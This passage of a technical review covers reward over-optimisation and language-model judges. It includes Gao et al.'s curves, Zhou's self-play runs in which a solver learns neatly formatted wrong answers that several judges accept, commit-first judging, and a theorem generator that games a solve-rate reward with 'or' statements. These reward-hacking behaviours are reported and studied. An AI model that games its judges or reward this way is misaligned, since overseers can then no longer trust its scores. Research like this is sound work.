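*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail altogether if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one output in a million scores 10,000, and training raises its frequency to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 10, although 99.9% of the output is unchanged and the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The average score can therefore become enormous with no improvement in quality.

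Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent this particular runaway, so a judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't cause it. But a maximum score doesn't protect against a flaw like the one in the running example, which needs a score of only 6.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. In theory, selection should keep improving quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent. A test by Gui and colleagues supports this caution. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Starling, the same family as the larger of Kwa and colleagues' two models, and found that picking the answers it scored highest made computer code less likely to be correct.

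### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used one reward model in place of people:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, defined true quality.
2. It compared pairs of answers, producing 100,000 labelled comparisons.
3. The researchers used these comparisons to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
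4. They optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and used the gold score as an outside check.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results:

gold score with best-of-N = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α captures the initial gain and β the later decline. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. It is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold scores for those three values of N would be 0.99, 1.25 and 1.16. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates.

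The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies declined less. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-N before peaking, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same pressure on the judge under both methods.

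A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent normal errors alone can't explain the decline, because with them the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length had stopped helping.

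The experiments scored answers to prompts, not training problems. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the curves don't show any mistakes it shares with the proxy.

### What later work has changed

The shape of the curves has held up in several other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design using best-of-N sampling, with N up to 405. It compared three reward models. The standard type gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but the gold model scored those answers lowest.

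Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the original model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data provide no information about the rest, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of those 2pM.

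With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit set by the data is about 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to about 4.5. Allowing a KL divergence much above log(pM) risks over-optimisation, because the data can't support further gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. We can't yet use the formula to set a limit for a language model that judges problems from a prompt, because nobody knows how many comparisons the model's general training is equivalent to.

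Gui and colleagues' tests suggest that a decline is less common than the 2022 curves might imply, at least for small N. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt, and measured whether the chosen response was correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were at least as likely to be correct as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One reward model did best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others made the results worse as soon as there was any selection, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32.

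A judge can also become less reliable when its input looks unfamiliar. Gui and colleagues gave Tulu, a reward model, answers to maths problems without the questions. The share of top-scoring answers that were correct peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. When they hid the question but kept the usual layout, the share did not fall significantly. The changed format may therefore have mattered more than the missing question.

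In these tests, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help almost as well as a measure based on the top scores did (0.972 versus 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This complicates the claim that average accuracy is a poor warning sign. An average can miss a rare flaw, but the reward models that failed in practice were usually poor rankers overall. The comparison relies on only nine cases in which a limit clearly helped.

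### When errors are harmless or helpful

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that scores every problem 20 points too high still picks the same winner. A judge can also rank the two worst candidates in the wrong order without changing the result, as long as neither of them wins.

Errors can be harmless in training too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push that training gives an output is

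push = probability of the output × (its score − the current average score)

Suppose the average score is 0.5 and the judge gives a worthless problem 0.3 when it deserves 0. Because 0.3 is still below average, training makes the problem rarer despite the error.

An error on a problem that the generator almost never writes does little harm at first. The low probability keeps the push tiny, so the problem initially becomes more common far more slowly than in the example where the odds doubled every round. This protection weakens as training continues. Shang and colleagues' proof guarantees that the error is harmless only if the problem is rare enough, and the required rarity increases exponentially with the length of training.

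Some of the judge's errors help training. Suppose the average score is 0.2, and the generator writes a mediocre problem worth 0.5 on 30% of its attempts and an excellent one worth 1 on 1% of them. The push training gives each problem is its frequency multiplied by the gap between its score and the average. That is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the mediocre problem and only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the excellent one. With accurate scores, training would therefore favour the mediocre problem first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. If the judge wrongly scored the mediocre problem 0, the average would drop to 0.05, and training would make the mediocre problem rarer and the excellent one more common.

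The same judge could therefore be harmless with one generator and harmful with another, depending on what each tends to write when training begins. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exactly calculated training steps. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues weighted each ranking mistake by how much harm their theory predicted. This weighted measure usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy, but its correlation with those results was sometimes weak.

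## Experiments in which a judge's score rose and quality did not

Years before language models could judge what people find interesting, researchers used an image classifier as a stand-in for human interest. The classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of its categories. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, describes the design, called an Innovation Engine. An evolutionary search repeatedly varies its pictures and uses the classifier's scores to choose which variations to keep. The developers hoped it would produce an endless stream of interesting creations. One of them, Jeff Clune, later worked on OMNI, which uses a language model in a similar role.

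### Images that satisfied a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this kind of search with a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The search keeps one champion picture for each category and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a champion at random and changes it slightly.
2. The classifier gives the new picture a confidence for every category.
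3. If the new picture beats the champion of any category, it takes that champion's place.

The researchers hoped for recognisable pictures. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in the champions was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, and many scored at least 99.99%. Yet most of the champions looked like abstract patterns that nobody would connect with the category without knowing its name.

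The patterns shared some features with the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier can tell a starfish from the other 999 categories using only some features that the others lack, so the search had to supply only those. Repeating a feature many times often raised the confidence a little further. Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides all possible pictures among its categories, including the vast majority that look nothing like a photograph. A picture can therefore be deep inside the "starfish" region even though it is far from any picture of a real starfish.

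Nguyen and colleagues tried two defences, with mixed results. They averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs, but after 4,000 generations the search still had pictures that scored 90% or more in 231 of the 1,000 categories. They also retrained the classifier with an extra category for fooling pictures. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this didn't help. On photographs, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved pictures from 88% to 12%, but the classifier seems to have learned to spot the pictures' style more than their lack of meaning, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred by hand into the new category.

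The classifier was of some use as a judge. Some of the evolved pictures resembled their categories, and a selective art competition at a university museum accepted and displayed them. Lehman and colleagues later evolved three-dimensional objects, multiplying the classifier's confidence across views from six angles so that an object had to look right from all of them. They asked 23 people to rank three images by their resemblance to a named category: one the classifier was confident about, one it was moderately confident about, and one evolved for a different category. The image from the wrong category did not come first overall in any of the 20 questions.

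That is a fairly easy test, because people were told what to look for and saw only examples from categories in which the search had succeeded. The same study also has a small example of a score rising without any change to the object. The classifier's confidence went up significantly when the search could choose the background colour.

### A solver that trains on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests language models as judges of answers rather than problems. The results matter here because an answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, so Zhou could measure exactly how far the judge's score moved away from the truth.

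The main experiment uses GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that acts as both solver and judge. Each round of self-play has three steps:

1. The solver writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the working, without a reference answer, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
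3. Training pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same problem and makes the solver more likely to write answers like the accepted one.

The outside check compares the solver's final answers with the known ones on 1,319 separate problems. It is never used in prompts or training. To keep the solver's accuracy low, Zhou also made it reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off. This left plenty of errors for the judge to catch or miss.

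Across three self-play runs, the average share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The judge was bad even before training, when acceptance exceeded accuracy by 0.51. Self-play widened that gap to 0.74. In longer runs with five rounds of self-play and a smaller test set, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy hardly changed.

The solver and judge are the same model, so acceptance could have risen because training made the judge more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained judge score the answers. Its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) still rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a 128-problem subset, so the answers had changed. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than those from before training, and they were neatly laid out but contained wrong arithmetic.

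In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers for matching the known solution. The gap then moved by less than 0.01, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not this style of training in general. But accuracy rose by only 0.03 even with this perfect reward. Either the training was too short or the format was too restrictive to teach the solver much, so the flat accuracy under the judge was only slightly worse than what was achievable.

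### Other judges accepted the same errors

If the solver had learned only the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught the errors. Zhou gave the same answers to models from other families and to larger Qwen models, none of which were used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after self-play. The last two columns show each judge's discrimination, the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. A judge that accepts answers at random has a discrimination of 0.

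| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Discrimination, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver's own judge) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

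The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers after self-play, barely fewer than the 57% that Llama, its strictest member, passed alone. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have passed about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). These figures come from the run with the weakest effect, and the panel averaged 65% across three runs.

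Self-play created many of these shared mistakes. In that run, all three judges accepted the solver's answers after training on 255 problems where at least one judge had not accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of those problems, no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73% without changing accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. A solver that has to satisfy three judges at once seems to learn errors that judges in general will accept.

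Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to one shared signal, how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, no voting rule can reject the most plausible errors, whether it requires a majority or unanimity. This conclusion depends on the assumption of a shared signal, which real judges fit only loosely. The correlations between the panel members' verdicts on wrong answers were between 0.29 and 0.38, so much of what each judge responds to is not shared with the others.

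### How large the gap can get

The gap has a ceiling that depends on the solver's accuracy. Let a be the accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m the share of right answers that it mistakenly rejects. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

acceptance = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting the accuracy leaves the gap:

gap = acceptance − a = (1 − a) × f − a × m

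Since f is at most 1 and a × m is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. If a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the gap for a solver that is right 20% of the time is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the same judge produces a gap of 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

This bound follows from the definitions, because a judge can accept at most 100% of answers. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but the experiments can only measure how close self-play gets to it. The table uses the solver's accuracy before training.

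| Setting | Accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

A small gap doesn't mean that the judge is good. When the solver could reason, the judge still accepted more than half of the solver's wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because the solver made few mistakes. The same judge would be much less reliable on harder problems, which are the ones a solver has most to learn from.

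### Choosing the best of 16 programs

A gap of this kind can appear without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, this time with its reasoning turned on, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, judge them itself, and keep one that it accepted. Hidden tests provided an outside check by running each program and comparing its output with the correct one. The acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 when the model wrote one program per problem and by 0.59 when it had 16 to choose from. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

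Some rise in acceptance was inevitable, because a judge that accepts nearly half of all programs will almost always accept at least one of 16. Quality barely rose, which is more informative because the judge had a chance to pick a better program from the 16.

Judges' verdicts also depended on their instructions. When the prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B to be strict, its acceptance rate for these programs was 0.11 below the true pass rate. With a more lenient prompt, its acceptance rate for the same programs was 0.72 above the true pass rate.

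### How far the result extends

A second full set of self-play runs, with Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge, gave less consistent results. Acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate rose. The runs differed only in their random seed, so exploitation of this judge was likely but not certain.

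In the three affected runs, the answers got longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. With Qwen, the accepted errors became shorter. A monitor for padded answers would have detected the problem in those three runs but not with Qwen.

The study is a single-author preprint. Its models are small for 2026, at 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest gaps come from a solver whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed. Several comparisons use only 128 problems. The programming result is the best evidence that the effect does not depend on suppressed reasoning, but that experiment involved selection without training.

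### Making the judge answer first

The judge that accepted so many wrong answers could solve 93% of the problems itself when it had to produce an answer of its own. Zhou compared several ways of making it use that ability:

- Told to work the problem out for itself before scoring, with the answer in view, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.
- Required to write down an answer of its own before comparing, and to accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. The solver's answer was still in view.
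- Required to solve the problem without seeing the solver's answer at all, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

The second method is commit-first judging. If the judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The first method's false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that, so the judge can't have been working independently under that method, despite its instructions, and reading the proposed answer had influenced its working.

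Zhou also trained a solver on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the exploitation, but the solver's accuracy stayed flat.

A larger token limit and the use of reasoning mode may account for some of the improvement. Zhou capped the ordinary judge's output at 256 tokens, or pieces of words. In the Gemma runs, the model that first solved the problems had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode turned on.

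The method also needs a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy in September with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using a standard prompt from DeepEval, a popular evaluation package. In each of 12 rounds, the search scored eight programs and used the two highest-scoring ones as the basis for the next eight. Half of each score came from the judge and half from visible tests. A separate set of hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

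One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 touch, so they should be merged, but 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 should stay separate. The winning program merged both pairs. No visible test covered this case, so only the judge could catch the error. The judge found the faulty line, described what the line did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Of the 96 programs, 90 in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. With commit-first judging, none did in either run.

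Commit-first judging made things worse on another task, reading durations from text. The two ordinary runs produced 37 and 41 high-scoring but faulty programs, while the two commit-first runs produced 50 and 75. Both ordinary runs still ended with fully correct programs. One commit-first run ended with programs that scored 0.99 but passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. The judge's own solution also passed two thirds, because it accepted badly formed durations that it should have rejected. The other commit-first run ended with programs that passed 96% of the tests, so the search doesn't always settle on the judge's mistake.

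On the remaining two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, which left nothing to exploit.

These results fit Zhou's argument, because the 7% limit is an average over many problems. The judge's false-positive rate can reach 100% on a single problem that it gets wrong, and a search that keeps working on that problem will tend to find the wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Gozel suggests checking a judge in advance by having it attempt each task a few times and running hidden tests on its solutions. This costs pennies. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time. It was also a better ordinary judge of that task than Opus, giving a high score to only 4 faulty programs out of 96.

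The check is less conclusive than Gozel suggests. A judge that solves a task one time in three would usually commit to a wrong answer, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly on the interval task in both runs. If one in three is the true rate, two correct commitments would happen about one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to tell whether Opus was lucky or better at the task than the check indicated.

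The study has only four small tasks and judges from a single company, and Gozel is founding a business that assesses automated evaluators. But it shows that an ordinary search can also exploit a much stronger judge than Zhou's. Gozel also looked at the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages. Commit-first judging could apply to 24 of the prompts, but none used it. Nine of the 24 had the judge reason step by step with the answer already in view, which is close to the method that failed in Zhou's tests.

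### Self-judging that improved a solver

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* that a model can learn from its own judgments. Their first task was Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. The solver was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge was a copy of it that stayed fixed throughout training.

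Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the solver found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and its real performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the solver improved by about 20% over its starting point, the same as when a program checked the answers. Training with this judge used no outside check, but the researchers arrived at the prompt by trying to reduce false positives, which they could only count by using a program that identified the correct answers.

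They then moved to simple integrals, where the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the solver kept improving. In another experiment, the model trained on integrals generated by a language model, again with its own verdicts as the reward. It scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The paper describes this as an 8% improvement. The score is one point above GPT-4o's, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the lead means little.

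A run with GPT-4o as the judge is the most useful comparison with Zhou. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam, and the solver, a version of Qwen trained on output from a DeepSeek model, started at 50%. After training on GPT-4o's verdicts, the solver reached 67%. A judge worse than the solver at integration could still teach it, presumably because checking an integral is easier than finding one. Differentiating the answer should give back the original function. Commit-first judging would have lost this advantage, because GPT-4o would have committed to a wrong answer on more than half of the problems and rejected correct solutions that didn't match it.

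The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that small judges are easy to exploit. They differ mainly in how well their judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge with 10% errors in each direction has a discrimination of about 0.8, so right answers earn far more reward than wrong ones. Zhou's judge started at 0.31 and fell to 0.06, which left training with almost nothing to reinforce except plausibility. Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final answer, without the solver's explanation, which removed one means of persuasion. Countdown and integration answers are also quick to check, whereas checking a word problem usually means solving it again.

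### Judging interest without an answer key

Mistakes by a judge of training problems are harder to detect than mistakes by any of these judges, because there is no quick way to check whether a problem is interesting. To count the judge's false positives, researchers must first choose a standard, such as people's ratings or how much a solver improves after training on the problem. Both are slow to collect, so a gap like the one in Zhou's experiments could go unnoticed.

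Once there is a standard for interest, the gap can be no larger than one minus the share of worthwhile problems, which replaces accuracy in the earlier limit. That share is probably low, because most possible problems are trivial variations. In the Crafter test by Zhang and colleagues, only 15 of the 105 feasible tasks counted as interesting, so a judge that accepted all 105 would have had a gap of 0.86. Language models that judge interest therefore work in the conditions where Zhou found the largest gaps.

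Judges of interest also read the candidate before forming an opinion, as the judge in Faldor and colleagues' system does. They can't easily commit to an answer first, because there is no single interesting problem for the candidate to match. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work a judge could commit to a list of criteria instead, but has not tested this. The judge would still have to decide whether each problem met the criteria, and a persuasive problem could influence that decision too.

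Commit-first judging worked on the maths problems because the judge could already solve 93% of them and only had to be made to use that ability. It is not clear that language models can judge how interesting a problem is as reliably. The models that Mishra and colleagues tested agreed poorly with people about machine-written maths problems, even though nobody had trained a generator to exploit them.

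## Training a generator to please a judge

Bailey and colleagues trained a generator on a judge's scores. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), the generator writes theorems for the solver to prove, and the judge scores the theorems. A program checks the proofs, so the judge can't reward the solver for a wrong answer. Zhou's judge did reward wrong answers, and its acceptance rate rose while accuracy stayed flat. The generator in SGS could still learn to write theorems that score well but teach the solver little.

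### What Lean checks

The theorems are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean theorem has premises and a conclusion in exact notation, and its proof is code. Lean's compiler accepts the proof only if every step follows from the premises and established results. The solver can try any argument for a theorem such as "if n is even, then n² is even", but it earns a reward only for code that compiles.

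The Lean compiler doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Fifty unrelated claims joined by "or" make a valid theorem as long as one of them is true. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would also accept a proof that all numbers are equal if one premise were 1 = 2. A generator could therefore fill a training run with provable theorems that teach the solver nothing.

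### The three roles and the reward

Bailey and colleagues start with 3,323 target theorems that they want the solver to prove. The solver, generator and judge all begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and extensive earlier training on Lean. The solver and generator then train separately, while the judge stays fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. For each target that the solver hasn't yet proved, the generator writes one related theorem that should be simpler and help with the target.
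2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and the compiler checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The judge scores each new theorem against its target, and the generator trains on a reward that combines this score with the solve rate.

A new theorem earns the generator nothing if the solver never proves it, or if it is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise,

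reward = (1 − solve rate) × judge's score

Suppose the judge scores theorems out of 1. The solver proves Theorem A, a sprawling statement, in one of eight attempts, and Theorem B, which is short and relevant, in four of eight. Neither is among the easiest 30%.

| Theorem | Solve rate | 1 − solve rate | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| B | 4/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

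B earns about two and a half times as much reward as A, but without the judge A would earn more, and training would favour sprawling theorems.

The formula multiplies the two parts, so the reward is zero if the judge gives a score of 0, however hard the theorem is, or if the solver never proves the theorem, even when the judge gives it a perfect score.

### How the judge scores a theorem

Here an interesting theorem is one that helps towards a target. The judge rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 (none) or 1 (some). If complexity is 3 or 4, the theorem scores 0. Otherwise,

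score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A directly useful theorem with one plain conclusion and no redundant premises scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 out of 8. The paper's main text gives a scale from 0 to 1 instead. The difference doesn't affect training, because the method rescales the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

The formula rewards neatness even without relevance. A theorem that has nothing to do with the target gets a relevance of 1 but can still score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, half the maximum. The rubric also has no item for contradictory premises. It does lower the score for complexity, which counteracts the tendency of many language models to rate problems as interesting because they are difficult.

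The researchers shaped much of the judge's taste. They ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the theorems that the generator wrote, and changed the judge's prompt to penalize them. They report that the details of the prompt greatly affected the theorems. The untrained judge gave a usable score only 54.7% of the time, so they trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. This raised the rate to over 99%, but may also have passed on some of GPT-4.1 mini's preferences.

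A detailed rubric can make a judge much more accurate. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge about which answer was better. The models' average accuracy was between 0.36 and 0.54 without a rubric, about what guessing would give, and between 0.64 and 0.84 with one. But these judges compared answers, not problems, and nobody had trained a model to exploit the rubrics.

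### The main run

The targets come from a collection of maths problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, that software translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed statements that existing provers could easily prove, or could disprove. They then drew 5,000 of the rest at random and dropped the 1,677 that GPT-5 mini labelled unprovable. Some false statements probably remain, so even a perfect solver might not reach 100%.

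The main run went through the targets more than 230 times and produced over 6 billion tokens. Its measure of success is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once. To estimate where each method would level off, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the number of outputs the models have produced, R₀ is the starting solve rate, A is the limit, and B sets how fast the curve approaches the limit. M is the number of outputs at which the solve rate is halfway from R₀ to A. With invented values of R₀ = 40%, A = 70% and B = 1, the solve rate would be 55% at M outputs and 67% at 9M. The last few points take most of the computation, so the researchers estimate the limit instead of waiting to reach it.

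The fitted limit for SGS was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. SGS passed that baseline's fitted limit in fewer than 80 rounds. The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in 4 million outputs, and SGS had proved almost 10% of those by 8 million outputs. That is twice as many outputs, but SGS had made steady progress on these targets from the start.

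After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also proved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, could prove within four attempts at each (a measure called pass@4). The comparison favors the small solver, which had eight attempts per round for about 200 rounds, or roughly 1,600 attempts at each target, and was training on those targets throughout. Bailey and colleagues use the larger model only as a reference point. Every result is for a fixed list of theorems, so the run doesn't show how much the solver improved on others.

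### Removing the judge

The researchers repeated the run with parts of the method missing.

| Version | Generator sees the targets | Generator trains | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No judge | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Fixed generator | Yes | No | No | Worse than "no judge", better than the baseline |
| No targets | No | Yes | No | No better than the baseline |

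Without the judge, the generator's theorems degenerated. After about 4 million outputs, it was producing many more theorems of usable difficulty, but the extra training material didn't help the solver prove more targets. Over 80% of the generated theorems came to have "or" in their conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly 10 times the average length of the targets'. With the judge, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

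Bailey and colleagues give two examples from round 195, both written for the same target about the sides of a triangle. With the judge, the generator wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, one of the cases a proof of the target needs. Without the judge, it wrote a convoluted statement full of "or".

The paper doesn't test why theorems with "or" get high rewards, but luck may be part of the reason. Suppose the theorem is "17 × 24 is 398, or 408, or 418". A proof needs only one true part, so a solver that picks a part at random and tries to prove it succeeds a third of the time. The solve-rate formula would give a reward of 0.67. With ten parts, nine of them false, the reward would be 0.9, but the solver would have learned no more about multiplication. This resembles the noisy TV, because the solver's failures come from chance.

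The generator exploited the solve-rate formula, and the judge limited the damage. A fixed generator is a simpler way to prevent this kind of collapse, and AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, uses one. But in this test, the solver soon mastered what the fixed generator could write. The supply of useful theorems then shrank until the solver had little to train on except the targets.

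The judge also can't help if the solver stops producing varied answers. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, its attempts at each theorem became nearly identical. Most solve rates were then 0 or 1, and the generator gets no reward for either, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated theorems.

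### How much the judge added

The full method's fitted limit is only 1.6 percentage points above the limit without the judge. Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve 100 times, using a random half of the data each time, and the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the limit by 1.6%, about as much as removing the judge did. These checks measure the uncertainty in fitting one run's curve, not the variation between runs.

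The full method was ahead of the version without a judge at every point in training, which is better evidence than the fitted limits. But the points on a cumulative curve aren't independent, so a lucky early lead can last. Most of the gain over the baseline remained without the judge and seems to come from showing the generator the targets and letting it train.

The large difference in "or"-conclusions is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. The rubric gives 0 to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, so the low share with the judge shows that the generator followed the rubric, not that the theorems were useful. Progress on the targets is the outside check, because neither the judge's score nor the generator's reward depends on whether the solver proves a target. By that measure, the judge helped slightly.

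The judge's average score started high and stayed high throughout the run. This could be because the theorems were good or because the generator had found flaws that the judge overlooked. The progress on the targets makes the first explanation more likely for the theorems as a group, but it doesn't show which theorems helped.

Bailey and colleagues also found that the solver trained on more of the theorems written for a target in the rounds before it proved that target, as they would expect if the theorems helped. But the solver can train on a theorem only after proving it, so general improvement in that area of maths could produce the same pattern.

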